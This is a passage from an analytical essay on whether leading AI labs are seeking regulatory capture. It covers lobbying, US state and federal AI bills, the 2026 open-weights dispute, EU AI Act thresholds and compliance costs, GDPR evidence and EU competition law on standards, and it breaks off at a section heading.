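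OpenAI has also sided with its accusers by arguing, along with Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz, for a federal standard that would override state AI rules. David Sacks led a late attempt to add such a provision to the defence bill in December 2025, but it failed (Insurance Journal, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were also among the main funders of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman would be unlikely to fund a campaign against a leading advocate of state regulation if OpenAI wanted heavy state rules as a barrier to newcomers.

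Anthropic is a harder case because it has supported binding rules more often. It first asked California to weaken SB 1047, including by removing the state's power to act before a model had caused harm. After Senator Wiener accepted some of its requests, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It later endorsed SB 53 outright. Jack Clark, one of its founders, criticised an early version of the RAISE Act partly because he thought its fines could endanger smaller companies. Bores disputed that, but the criticism is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic wanted to burden small rivals.

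The leading labs openly disagreed over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators to look for catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* says these evaluations would take place every four months, while Axios says every six. The state attorney general could sue companies that didn't comply. Anthropic supported these terms, while OpenAI endorsed a version without them and warned of confusion, as Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

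The proposal may not become law. The Senate put it into an economic development bill, but the House version has no such rules (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators had not agreed by 3 December, and the bill will expire if they don't finish by the end of the session on 5 January.

If Anthropic already does most of the required testing, the proposal would cost it less than it would cost OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic could in principle gain at their expense. But all three can easily pay for evaluators, and there is no obvious reason to expect the difference to affect competition between them. If small developers are exempt, they would gain nothing from the proposal's defeat.

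Spending figures show that the labs now take politics seriously. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, a record for each. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) found that employees gave to candidates and political committees while legislators were considering the new rules. Neither figure shows what anyone asked for in return, and the donations came from individuals, who may have had their own reasons.

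Most of the bills in the table exempt small developers, which weakens the charge that they would crush start-ups. But the exemptions don't fully answer Andreessen Horowitz's objection, because the rules could still reach companies close behind the leading labs. The burden on those companies depends on what the rules require. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and an open-weight developer can do nearly all of that. SB 1047's duty of care for modified copies would have been much harder on open-weight developers, even though it would have applied to only a few companies.

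### The July 2026 dispute

On 20 July 2026, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting foreign open models. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, these plans included a Commerce Department proposal to put Chinese labs on a trade blacklist and a White House proposal to let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried that restrictions would hurt innovation had stopped each attempt, but some of them had since left and Chinese models had become much stronger.

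An anonymous source claimed that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open-source models. This would be some of the best evidence for the capture theory if a document confirmed it, but the source named no lab, and "allies" could mean almost anyone.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published their letter defending open weights four days later. In it, they asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid premature restrictions. They also defended distillation as a normal technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft.

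Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the weekend. PPC Land counted 77 signatories, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* called Anthropic the only frontier lab that had declined. Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Google's and OpenAI's signatures are some evidence against that charge, but the letter committed them to nothing, and OpenAI was also warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models.

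Amodei replied on the Monday. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban and listed three measures he supported: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release. Anthropic could benefit commercially from the first two. Chinese labs with fewer chips would build weaker open models, and less distillation would make it harder for them to approach Claude's abilities cheaply.

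This is why his opposition to a ban did not satisfy critics such as Masnick. Measures that made Chinese open models worse would give Anthropic some of the same protection as a ban, though more slowly. Axios reports that critics see distillation as a standard part of AI development and think Anthropic is poorly placed to object to it, because the company had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books.

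Amodei does have a separate reason for each measure. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. He argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, and that the most dangerous model might be one a government trained in secret. He had set out this view six months earlier. The argument supports limits on chips even if no Chinese company ever competes with Anthropic.

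He also spoke against a ban, the measure that would have protected his company most directly, while officials were considering it. That is some evidence of sincerity, though not much, because supporting a ban would have angered many developers who are also customers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after reaching a valuation of $965 billion in May, so it had a great deal of money at stake as well as a cause, and could be both Baptist and bootlegger in Yandle's terms.

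On paper, the testing proposal is the fairest of the three to open-weight developers. It would apply to closed models too, exempt weaker models, and base judgments about the risk of open weights on evidence. Its effect would depend on whether open models had to pass with their safeguards removed. Whether that requirement would be justified depends on the risk of misuse, not on why Amodei wants the tests.

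### Permission to cooperate

A day before the July letter, four members of Congress from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let AI companies share information about serious security risks without breaking antitrust law. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce those risks. The listed risks include weapons of mass destruction, models that escape human control, and distillation that seriously threatens national security when done by China or other named countries.

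Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that labs need this protection. It cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept the forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation. If several labs agreed to restrict early access to a powerful model, a court might treat this as an illegal limit on output, and public safety is a weak defence in American antitrust law. The article's authors are not neutral, since they helped develop the proposal the bill draws on, but a lab's lawyers would probably see the risk similarly.

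The bill has real safeguards. Companies would have to tell the Justice Department before they coordinated a delay. If sued, they would have to prove they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The government could still ask a court to stop them if their agreement was likely to increase overall risk.

Two gaps could matter to open-weight developers. The bill expressly rules out boycotts and price-fixing in its part on sharing information, but not in its part on agreements to delay or limit AI. It also does not restrict these agreements to the companies' own models. Several cloud providers might therefore agree not to host a competitor's open-weight model and argue that their exclusive purpose was safety. They might well lose, given the burden of proof. But the notice to the Justice Department would be confidential, so the competitor might not know about the agreement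 until customers could no longer find its model.

*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists Google and several safety groups among the bill's supporters, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Their absence doesn't mean they opposed the bill, since both had earlier suggested that antitrust law held back cooperation on security. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators also tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption into annual defence legislation.

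AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption.

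Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. Competitors that agree to slow down can save money on training and worry less about losing customers to a better model, which is what a cartel would want. But a lab could consistently make both requests. If it believes the race is dangerous, it would want a law to slow everyone and, until one passed, permission to slow down by agreement. The agreement would also help rivals outside it catch up, including Chinese open-weight labs. An exemption would therefore look much more like capture if it let the labs restrain outsiders than if it only let them delay their own models.

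### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms. The Commerce Department could block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

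Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. According to Roll Call (2026), an early version of that act included a three-year override of state laws on developing AI models. Both bills require outside evaluation and override state laws such as SB 53. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

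The draft would also have stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. If the Commerce Department asked a court for an order blocking a model, the court would have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

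Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft turned the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some newer ideas. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. He promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argued that officials must be able to stop a dangerous model before arguing about it, and that Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first.

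Anthropic had a recent reason to fear such a power. In June, after a disagreement about how serious a security flaw was, the government had imposed export controls that took the company's two strongest models offline for nearly three weeks. A company in that position would want a court to check the officials' decisions, whether or not it cared about safety.

The draft is good evidence that Anthropic's commercial interests influence its lobbying, but poor evidence that the company wants to burden its rivals. Cheap audits would cost a small developer less than licensed ones, and making it hard to block models would protect open-weight developers too. Critics can call this capture, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed probably would. If it is capture, the public loses some protection, while competitors lose little or nothing.

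### Amodei's November proposals

The argument about the pace of AI development began in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned. Amodei published an essay calling for more oversight of the most advanced AI, and Altman agreed within hours. Sacks dismissed the alarm as a political ploy and suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also asked why the labs needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

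A lab that slows down alone may lose its customers to labs that don't, and the danger would remain. That is a fair answer to Sacks, though it would be more convincing if labs also made some sacrifices themselves. Anthropic has made limited ones, and by the end of November it had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the initial training of its next model for six weeks.

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, with much tougher proposals than the leaked draft. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may be used to help develop the next one. Amodei also suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases. The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative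 to humans. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic response to Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

Sacks again called this regulatory capture, this time for an economic reason. He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models. He said the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. His point about fixed costs is sound, and a company with 50 small models would pay far more if each needed its own audit.

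But Amodei aimed his proposals at frontier AI companies. A business that adapts a small model to answer questions from its staff is not one, so Sacks's example would be a problem only if Congress defined frontier companies too broadly. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and customise, so pressure to extend the rules later is quite possible. For now, medium-sized developers close to the frontier have the most reason to object, because they would have to pay nearly the same fixed costs as the leaders from much lower revenue.

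The proposed wait is harder to explain as protection. In December, the best open model was about three months behind the best closed one, and the wait would last roughly as long. Chinese labs would not have to obey an American law, so they could catch up while Anthropic and OpenAI waited. But the wait could help whichever American lab was ahead, because its American rivals could not quickly overtake it with a new model. If Congress also adopted Amodei's limits on chips, the Chinese labs would slow down too.

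People can worry about capture and still want regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks AI needs rules but doesn't want to leave them to Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislators could address both concerns by adopting outside testing and having independent experts choose the tests and decide which developers are exempt.

### The critics' own interests

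The companies and investors that accuse the labs of capture also stand to gain from the position they take. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, including the open-weight developer Mistral, and says in its op-ed that it has met thousands that build on open models. Safety rules that raised start-ups' costs would reduce the value of its investments. Sacks is a venture capitalist too. LeCun made his accusation while working for Meta, which was then giving away its Llama models. That put pressure on the prices of companies that sold access to theirs.

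Many signers of the July letter profit when people run open models. Microsoft rents out computers to run them, Dell sells the servers, and Hugging Face hosts the models. It is a little more surprising that Google and OpenAI signed, but both may have wanted to avoid becoming unpopular with developers, as Anthropic has.

Nvidia has an even more direct interest. Nine days before the letter appeared, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) posted a news report that the Senate's defence bill might include three proposals to limit China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Such limits, also the first measure on Amodei's list, would reduce Nvidia's sales. Punchbowl News' *Chip industry fights 'America First' export control proposal* reports that the chip industry's trade association urged congressional leaders to remove export rules that Banks had put into a defence bill.

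The critics' interests don't make them wrong about compliance costs, just as Anthropic's interests don't make it wrong about biological weapons. Yandle's theory applies to both coalitions. Researchers and non-profits such as Mozilla, which signed the letter, have long defended openness on principle, while some of the companies in the same coalition expect to make money from it. Giving start-ups and researchers more computing power, as the letter requests, would help many people who can't afford it, and Nvidia would probably sell a lot of chips as a result.

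FTC chair Ferguson thinks competition between model developers already looks healthy. In a talk that Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) covered in August, he worried more that companies with monopolies in chips, energy or construction could squeeze the developers that depend on them.

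## How heavily do safety rules weigh on smaller developers in practice?

So far, the strictest AI safety rules cover few small developers. The EU, California and New York all set thresholds based on how much computation a developer uses to train a model, and the two states added a revenue threshold. The EU's computation threshold for the most capable models is a tenth of the American one and applies regardless of revenue, so it is the most likely to cover a medium-sized company.

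| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | As a rule of thumb, providers of models trained with over 10²³ operations that can generate language, images or video | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumably, providers of models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | All of the above, plus risk assessment, security and incident reports |
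| SB 53 (California), frontier developers | Developers that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report with each new model, reports of serious incidents |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus a published safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | The same two groups as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 |

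New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. On 27 March 2026 the governor signed an amended version that changed this threshold and closely tracks California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both laws could still be overturned. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm DWT calls them prime targets for a federal challenge.

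The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act left its thresholds unchanged and dealt mainly with delayed standards and deadlines for high-risk systems. A model that reaches the 10²⁵ threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks but can argue that the model is an exception and poses no such risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if the model is capable enough.

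The EU rules exempt open-source developers from preparing technical documentation and information for companies that build on their models, but these developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* summarises its three other conditions: a free and open-source licence, no monetisation, and public weights with information on the model's architecture and use.

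Many open-weight models fail the licence condition. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research use or require some commercial users to buy a separate licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 restricts commercial users in this way. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that a company selling access to models needs a separate agreement if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12-month period. Such clauses stop big cloud companies from profiting from a model without paying its developer, so an open-weight developer may have to choose between the exemption and an important source of income.

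### How many developers are above the lines?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, from 12 developers: Anthropic, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, Saudi Aramco, xAI and Z.ai. None was small in the usual sense. Even Inflection and Mistral had each raised over $1 billion. Meta, Nvidia and Mistral had published the weights of at least one model on the list (Mistral's for research only), and xAI did the same in August 2025.

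These counts are rough. Developers often don't disclose how they trained a model, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates the training compute from the model's test scores. When checked against models whose compute is known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might have been over the threshold. Only xAI's Grok-3 had a solid estimate above 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had a speculative one. The other leading labs have very probably trained models above 10²⁶ since.

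Most of the later open-weight models for which Epoch AI has an estimate are below the EU's line for systemic risk. Its table of models up to mid-2026 lists 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The DeepSeek figure is 3% below the line, well within the margin of error, and a slightly larger successor would lose the open-source exemption completely.

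The 10²³ threshold covers many more open developers. In an older count of 81 models above it, Epoch AI found that almost half had downloadable weights, and most of those were trained with less than 10²⁴ operations. A university or a small company might train a model of this size, but these models carry the lightest duties. The rules affect few developers who only adapt someone else's model. According to Pinsent Masons, when the AI Office drafted its rule on modifications, it knew of no modification large enough to make the modifier a provider of a systemic-risk model.

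### What does compliance cost?

The best-known cost estimates are for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They come from a 2021 study that the think tank CEPS led and the European Commission paid for. The researchers listed the tasks the law would require, estimated how long each would take and multiplied the hours by typical wages. They concluded that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

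The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) to warn that a small company with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, roughly the top of the range plus a year's maintenance. Andrea Renda, who led the CEPS work, objected that many companies already have such a system. Mills's *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026) attributes a much lower estimate to the Commission, €23,850 to €40,400 for each system of certain kinds.

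There are few good public estimates of compliance costs for general-purpose models, but training costs give a sense of scale. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, training a model with 10²⁵ operations costs tens of millions of dollars. If training costs €30 million, even the €400,000 system would add only 1.3%.

The rules for systemic risk probably cost more than that, because they require specialist testing and strong security. Suppose a company needs ten extra staff at €200,000 each and €1 million of outside testing a year (all invented numbers). That €3 million would be 10% of its training bill, which is a real burden for an investor-funded company but is unlikely to decide whether it trains the model. The share of total spending would be lower, since developers also spend heavily on experiments and staff.

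Training a model with 10²³ operations costs about a hundredth as much, or €300,000 in this example, so a €400,000 system would cost more than training the model. But the AI Act doesn't require such a system from a developer that only publishes a model of this size. If a copyright policy and a data summary took €20,000 of staff time, they would add about 7% to the training cost. For a volunteer group, the main difficulty might be finding someone willing to do this work in their free time.

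### What relief do small companies get?

Small and medium-sized companies that sign the Code of Practice can ask the AI Office for help, including with outside testing. The AI Act also gives them priority in regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test a system under a regulator's supervision. However, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), member states have until August 2027 to have a sandbox running, a year after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

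The Act also limits fines for small companies. For most breaches, a small company's maximum fine is a fixed sum or a share of its turnover, whichever is lower. The separate article on general-purpose models, as legislators adopted it in 2024, has no such clause. Its maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan gives these figures in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A start-up with €5 million in revenue would in theory risk a fine of three times its revenue, while a leading lab with €20 billion would risk 3%. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum on a start-up, but a cautious investor might still ask about it.

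In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending some of the relief, including simpler documentation and lighter penalties, to companies slightly too large to meet the EU's definition of a small business. This would mostly help companies with high-risk systems.

A harmonised standard could help small developers of general-purpose models more, because it would specify what is enough to comply. But the Commission had not requested one for these models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. For now, a small developer that doesn't sign the Code will probably need lawyers.

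### What happened under the GDPR?

Critics who expect AI rules to entrench large companies often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Economists have had years to measure its effects, which nobody can yet do for AI safety rules.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users, so their loss may not have mattered much. The drop in new apps mattered more because nobody can tell in advance which app will be a hit, so half as many attempts means fewer hits. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to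 enter the market, the researchers estimated that the law would eventually cut both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

The law affected almost every app with European users at the same time, so the study had to rely heavily on comparing the periods before and after. Other changes in the store could therefore explain part of the drop.

For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, before and after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. Within a week, websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, mostly because Google's and Facebook's shares grew.

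Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, although an effect persisted in advertising, the area regulators were watching most closely. This supports the critics' view that a rule can favour large companies, but also suggests that the advantage may not last without pressure from regulators.

AI safety rules differ from the GDPR in three ways that make the same outcome less likely. The GDPR applies to nearly any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including a student with a free app, while most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. The GDPR also limited the data that many apps and advertisers depended on, whereas most AI safety rules so far require testing and paperwork. Finally, an app can cost a few thousand euros to make, so a modest legal bill can end the project, but the same bill would be a negligible part of the budget for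 a model trained with 10²⁵ operations. The GDPR is a better guide to what would happen if legislators applied strict AI duties to everyone.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) defends regulation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that good rules often help innovation. He cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. But the average effect across an industry can be small even when the effect on its smallest companies is large, so this evidence doesn't answer the critics' main worry.

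### Demands from customers

The small suppliers in Johnson's study lost business because websites dropped them, presumably to avoid legal trouble. AI developers that the law exempts could lose business in the same way. Mills notes that companies using high-risk AI can't pass their legal responsibility on to the supplier. A hospital will therefore want evidence that a model is safe, even if the law doesn't require the developer to produce any.

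The EU's open-source exemption could put open models at a disadvantage. An exempt developer doesn't have to write documentation for companies that build on its model, but a company that builds a high-risk system on that model still has to document the system. The company could test the model itself, which open weights make easier, or pay for a closed model that comes with documentation. A small company without a testing team may well choose the closed model.

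Governments can encourage this caution without passing any rule. The Decoder reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, predicted the Trump administration would use "soft law" against Chinese open-weight models. For example, the Federal Reserve might warn banks about backdoors in them. Ball thought such warnings could deter regulated companies from using the models even if the reasons were weak. If he is right, a start-up that sells banks a product built on a Chinese model could lose those customers without breaking any law.

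There is little systematic evidence on how often customers ask exempt AI developers for compliance documents. Such requests are probably common in banking and health care, where buyers already question software suppliers closely, and rare among programmers who download a model to try it out.

### Have open releases slowed?

Open-weight model releases did not slow after August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, which suggests that the rules are not stifling them. Epoch AI's table lists at least a dozen open-weight models released between then and June 2026, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Thinking Machines, a new American company, published its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

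Open models have not fallen far behind either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put their average lag at around three months in October 2025, and the 2026 estimates of general ability are mostly similar. But these figures track the best models from well-funded developers, so they would miss a university group that gave up publishing a modest model because of the paperwork.

Some companies have become less open. Meta, which had done much to popularise open weights, offered its Muse Spark model only through its own service in April 2026. Alibaba, another major publisher of open weights, kept Qwen3.7-Max's weights private in May. Safety rules could have contributed, but both companies also had an obvious commercial reason, since a strong model earns more if customers have to pay for access.

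Releases may have continued partly because some developers ignore the rules. The AI Act requires even open-source developers to publish summaries of their training data. When the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin checked these summaries in August 2026, it found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. If the Commission doesn't pursue the other Chinese providers, the rules will weigh most on the developers that obey them, and a small European company can't easily ignore its home regulator.

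The Commission may not have enough staff to pursue every developer. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). So far, the Commission has looked at leading developers first. In November 2026 it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

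### Who has withheld models, and whom have governments stopped?

Several companies have kept AI products out of Europe, but mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release an upcoming image-capable Llama model in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its problem was with training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not with the AI Act. The licence for Llama 4, published in April 2025, also denied EU-based companies the right to use its multimodal models, so a European start-up could not lawfully build on the weights even if it found them online. In June 2024 Apple delayed AI features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which is meant to make large platforms more open to competitors.

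These decisions hurt smaller European developers. They also show that a company can withhold a model to pressure legislators, so its stated reason isn't always the whole reason.

The most forceful government action so far applied to a leading lab. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred anyone who was not a US national, including foreign employees of American companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June, Anthropic said the government would let a select group of large American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again a day later. OpenAI also initially limited its GPT-5.6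 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

Officials stopped the strongest closed models while Chinese developers went on publishing weights, and Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of Fable 5. This is hard to explain if the leading labs control safety policy. But the episode was an ad hoc use of export controls, so it is weak evidence of how ordinary safety rules will affect companies of different sizes.

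Smaller companies still suffered as customers. During the partial reopening, only large American organisations had Mythos 5, which excluded foreign companies and American start-ups. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos, then lost it within days of Anthropic's offer. A company that ran open weights on its own machines would not have been affected.

### How the lines drift

A fixed threshold covers more developers each year because computation gets cheaper. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index for a fall in hardware costs of about 30% a year. If training costs fell at that rate, then:

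cost of reaching the threshold after *t* years = cost today × 0.7ᵗ

A €30 million training run would cost about €10 million after three years and €3.5 million after six. By then, a modest-sized company could have the same duties as Google. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, up from the 33 that Epoch AI had found by mid-2025.

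Developers are also learning to get more from the same amount of computation, which lets capable models stay below the regulatory threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, almost matching the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that GPT-5 used nearly seven times as much computation as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The EU would presume that GPT-5, but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has systemic risk.

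Raising the threshold would spare smaller companies but also exempt more capable models. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu). MLex reported that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold by July 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to MLex's Luca Bertuzzi (2026).

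One alternative is a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would catch only about 14 to 16 new models a year. This would permanently exempt most small developers. But the rule would stop covering today's models as larger ones appeared, even though today's models would be no less dangerous.

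New York's original cost threshold would have had the opposite effect over time. As training got cheaper, a developer could have used more than 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million and been exempt from the law. The revenue threshold that replaced it is less burdensome for small companies, and its coverage changes little as technology improves. But a laboratory with billions from investors and hardly any sales could train one of the world's most powerful models and still avoid most of the duties.

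## When does EU competition law forbid a standard that excludes competitors?

EU competition law doesn't require standards to be affordable for every competitor, so a standard can be lawful even if it costs small developers far more than large ones. An authority or a court can strike down a standard under Article 101 only if it finds that companies agreed on the standard or their association adopted it, and that the standard restricts competition by object or by effect.

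The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) devote a chapter to standards. It covers agreements that mainly set technical or quality requirements for products, services or production methods. It can also cover the conditions for getting a quality mark, so an agreement among several labs on what a model must do to earn a safety certificate would probably count.

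The Commission starts from the view that standards usually help competition. They lower costs, let products from different companies work together, and can maintain quality and safety. A critic of a safety standard therefore has to explain why it is an exception.

### How a standard shuts competitors out

Several technologies can compete for a place in a standard while a committee is drafting it. Once the committee has chosen one, companies that use another may struggle to enter the market or have to leave it. Some exclusion is unavoidable, since a standard for electrical plugs, for example, has to specify a particular design. The European Commission worries more when a standard requires one technology exclusively, when members must promise to use nothing else, or when the drafters kept some companies out without good reason.

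In one of the Commission's examples, most companies in an industry help to write a safety standard. Before they finish, a newcomer develops a product that performs just as well, and the standards body's technical committee recognises this. The final standard, which the industry uses widely, nevertheless defines the permitted designs so that they exclude the newcomer's product and others like it, without objective justification. The Commission thinks such a standard would probably restrict competition and would be unlikely to qualify for an exemption.

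That case is easy because the committee has already accepted that the new product is equivalent. Real disputes are usually about whether it is. The makers of the established product will say that the newcomer's version is less safe, and a judge with no engineering training has to decide whether they are right.

A company may also be able to meet a standard in principle but lack effective access to it. It may be unable to get the specification or a licence for a patent it needs to comply. Prohibitive or discriminatory terms can be as bad as no access. The owner of an essential patent might wait until the industry depends on the standard and then demand an excessive fee, a tactic known as hold-up. The Commission doesn't presume that owning such a patent gives a company market power, so market power must be shown in each case.

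A standard may harm competition in a market other than the one it is written for. The Commission lists four markets that a standard can affect: the products themselves, the technology that goes into them, the writing of standards, and testing and certification. For example, a safety standard could give one testing company a monopoly even if it left developers free to compete.

### Conditions that usually make a standard safe

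A standard normally raises no concern if all competitors in the affected markets can help write it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can get access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A standard that fails some or all of these conditions is not presumed illegal, but the companies must then assess its likely effects themselves. Evidence that a committee met in private is a reason to look more closely, but a critic still has to show that the standard restricts competition.

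### Restriction by object

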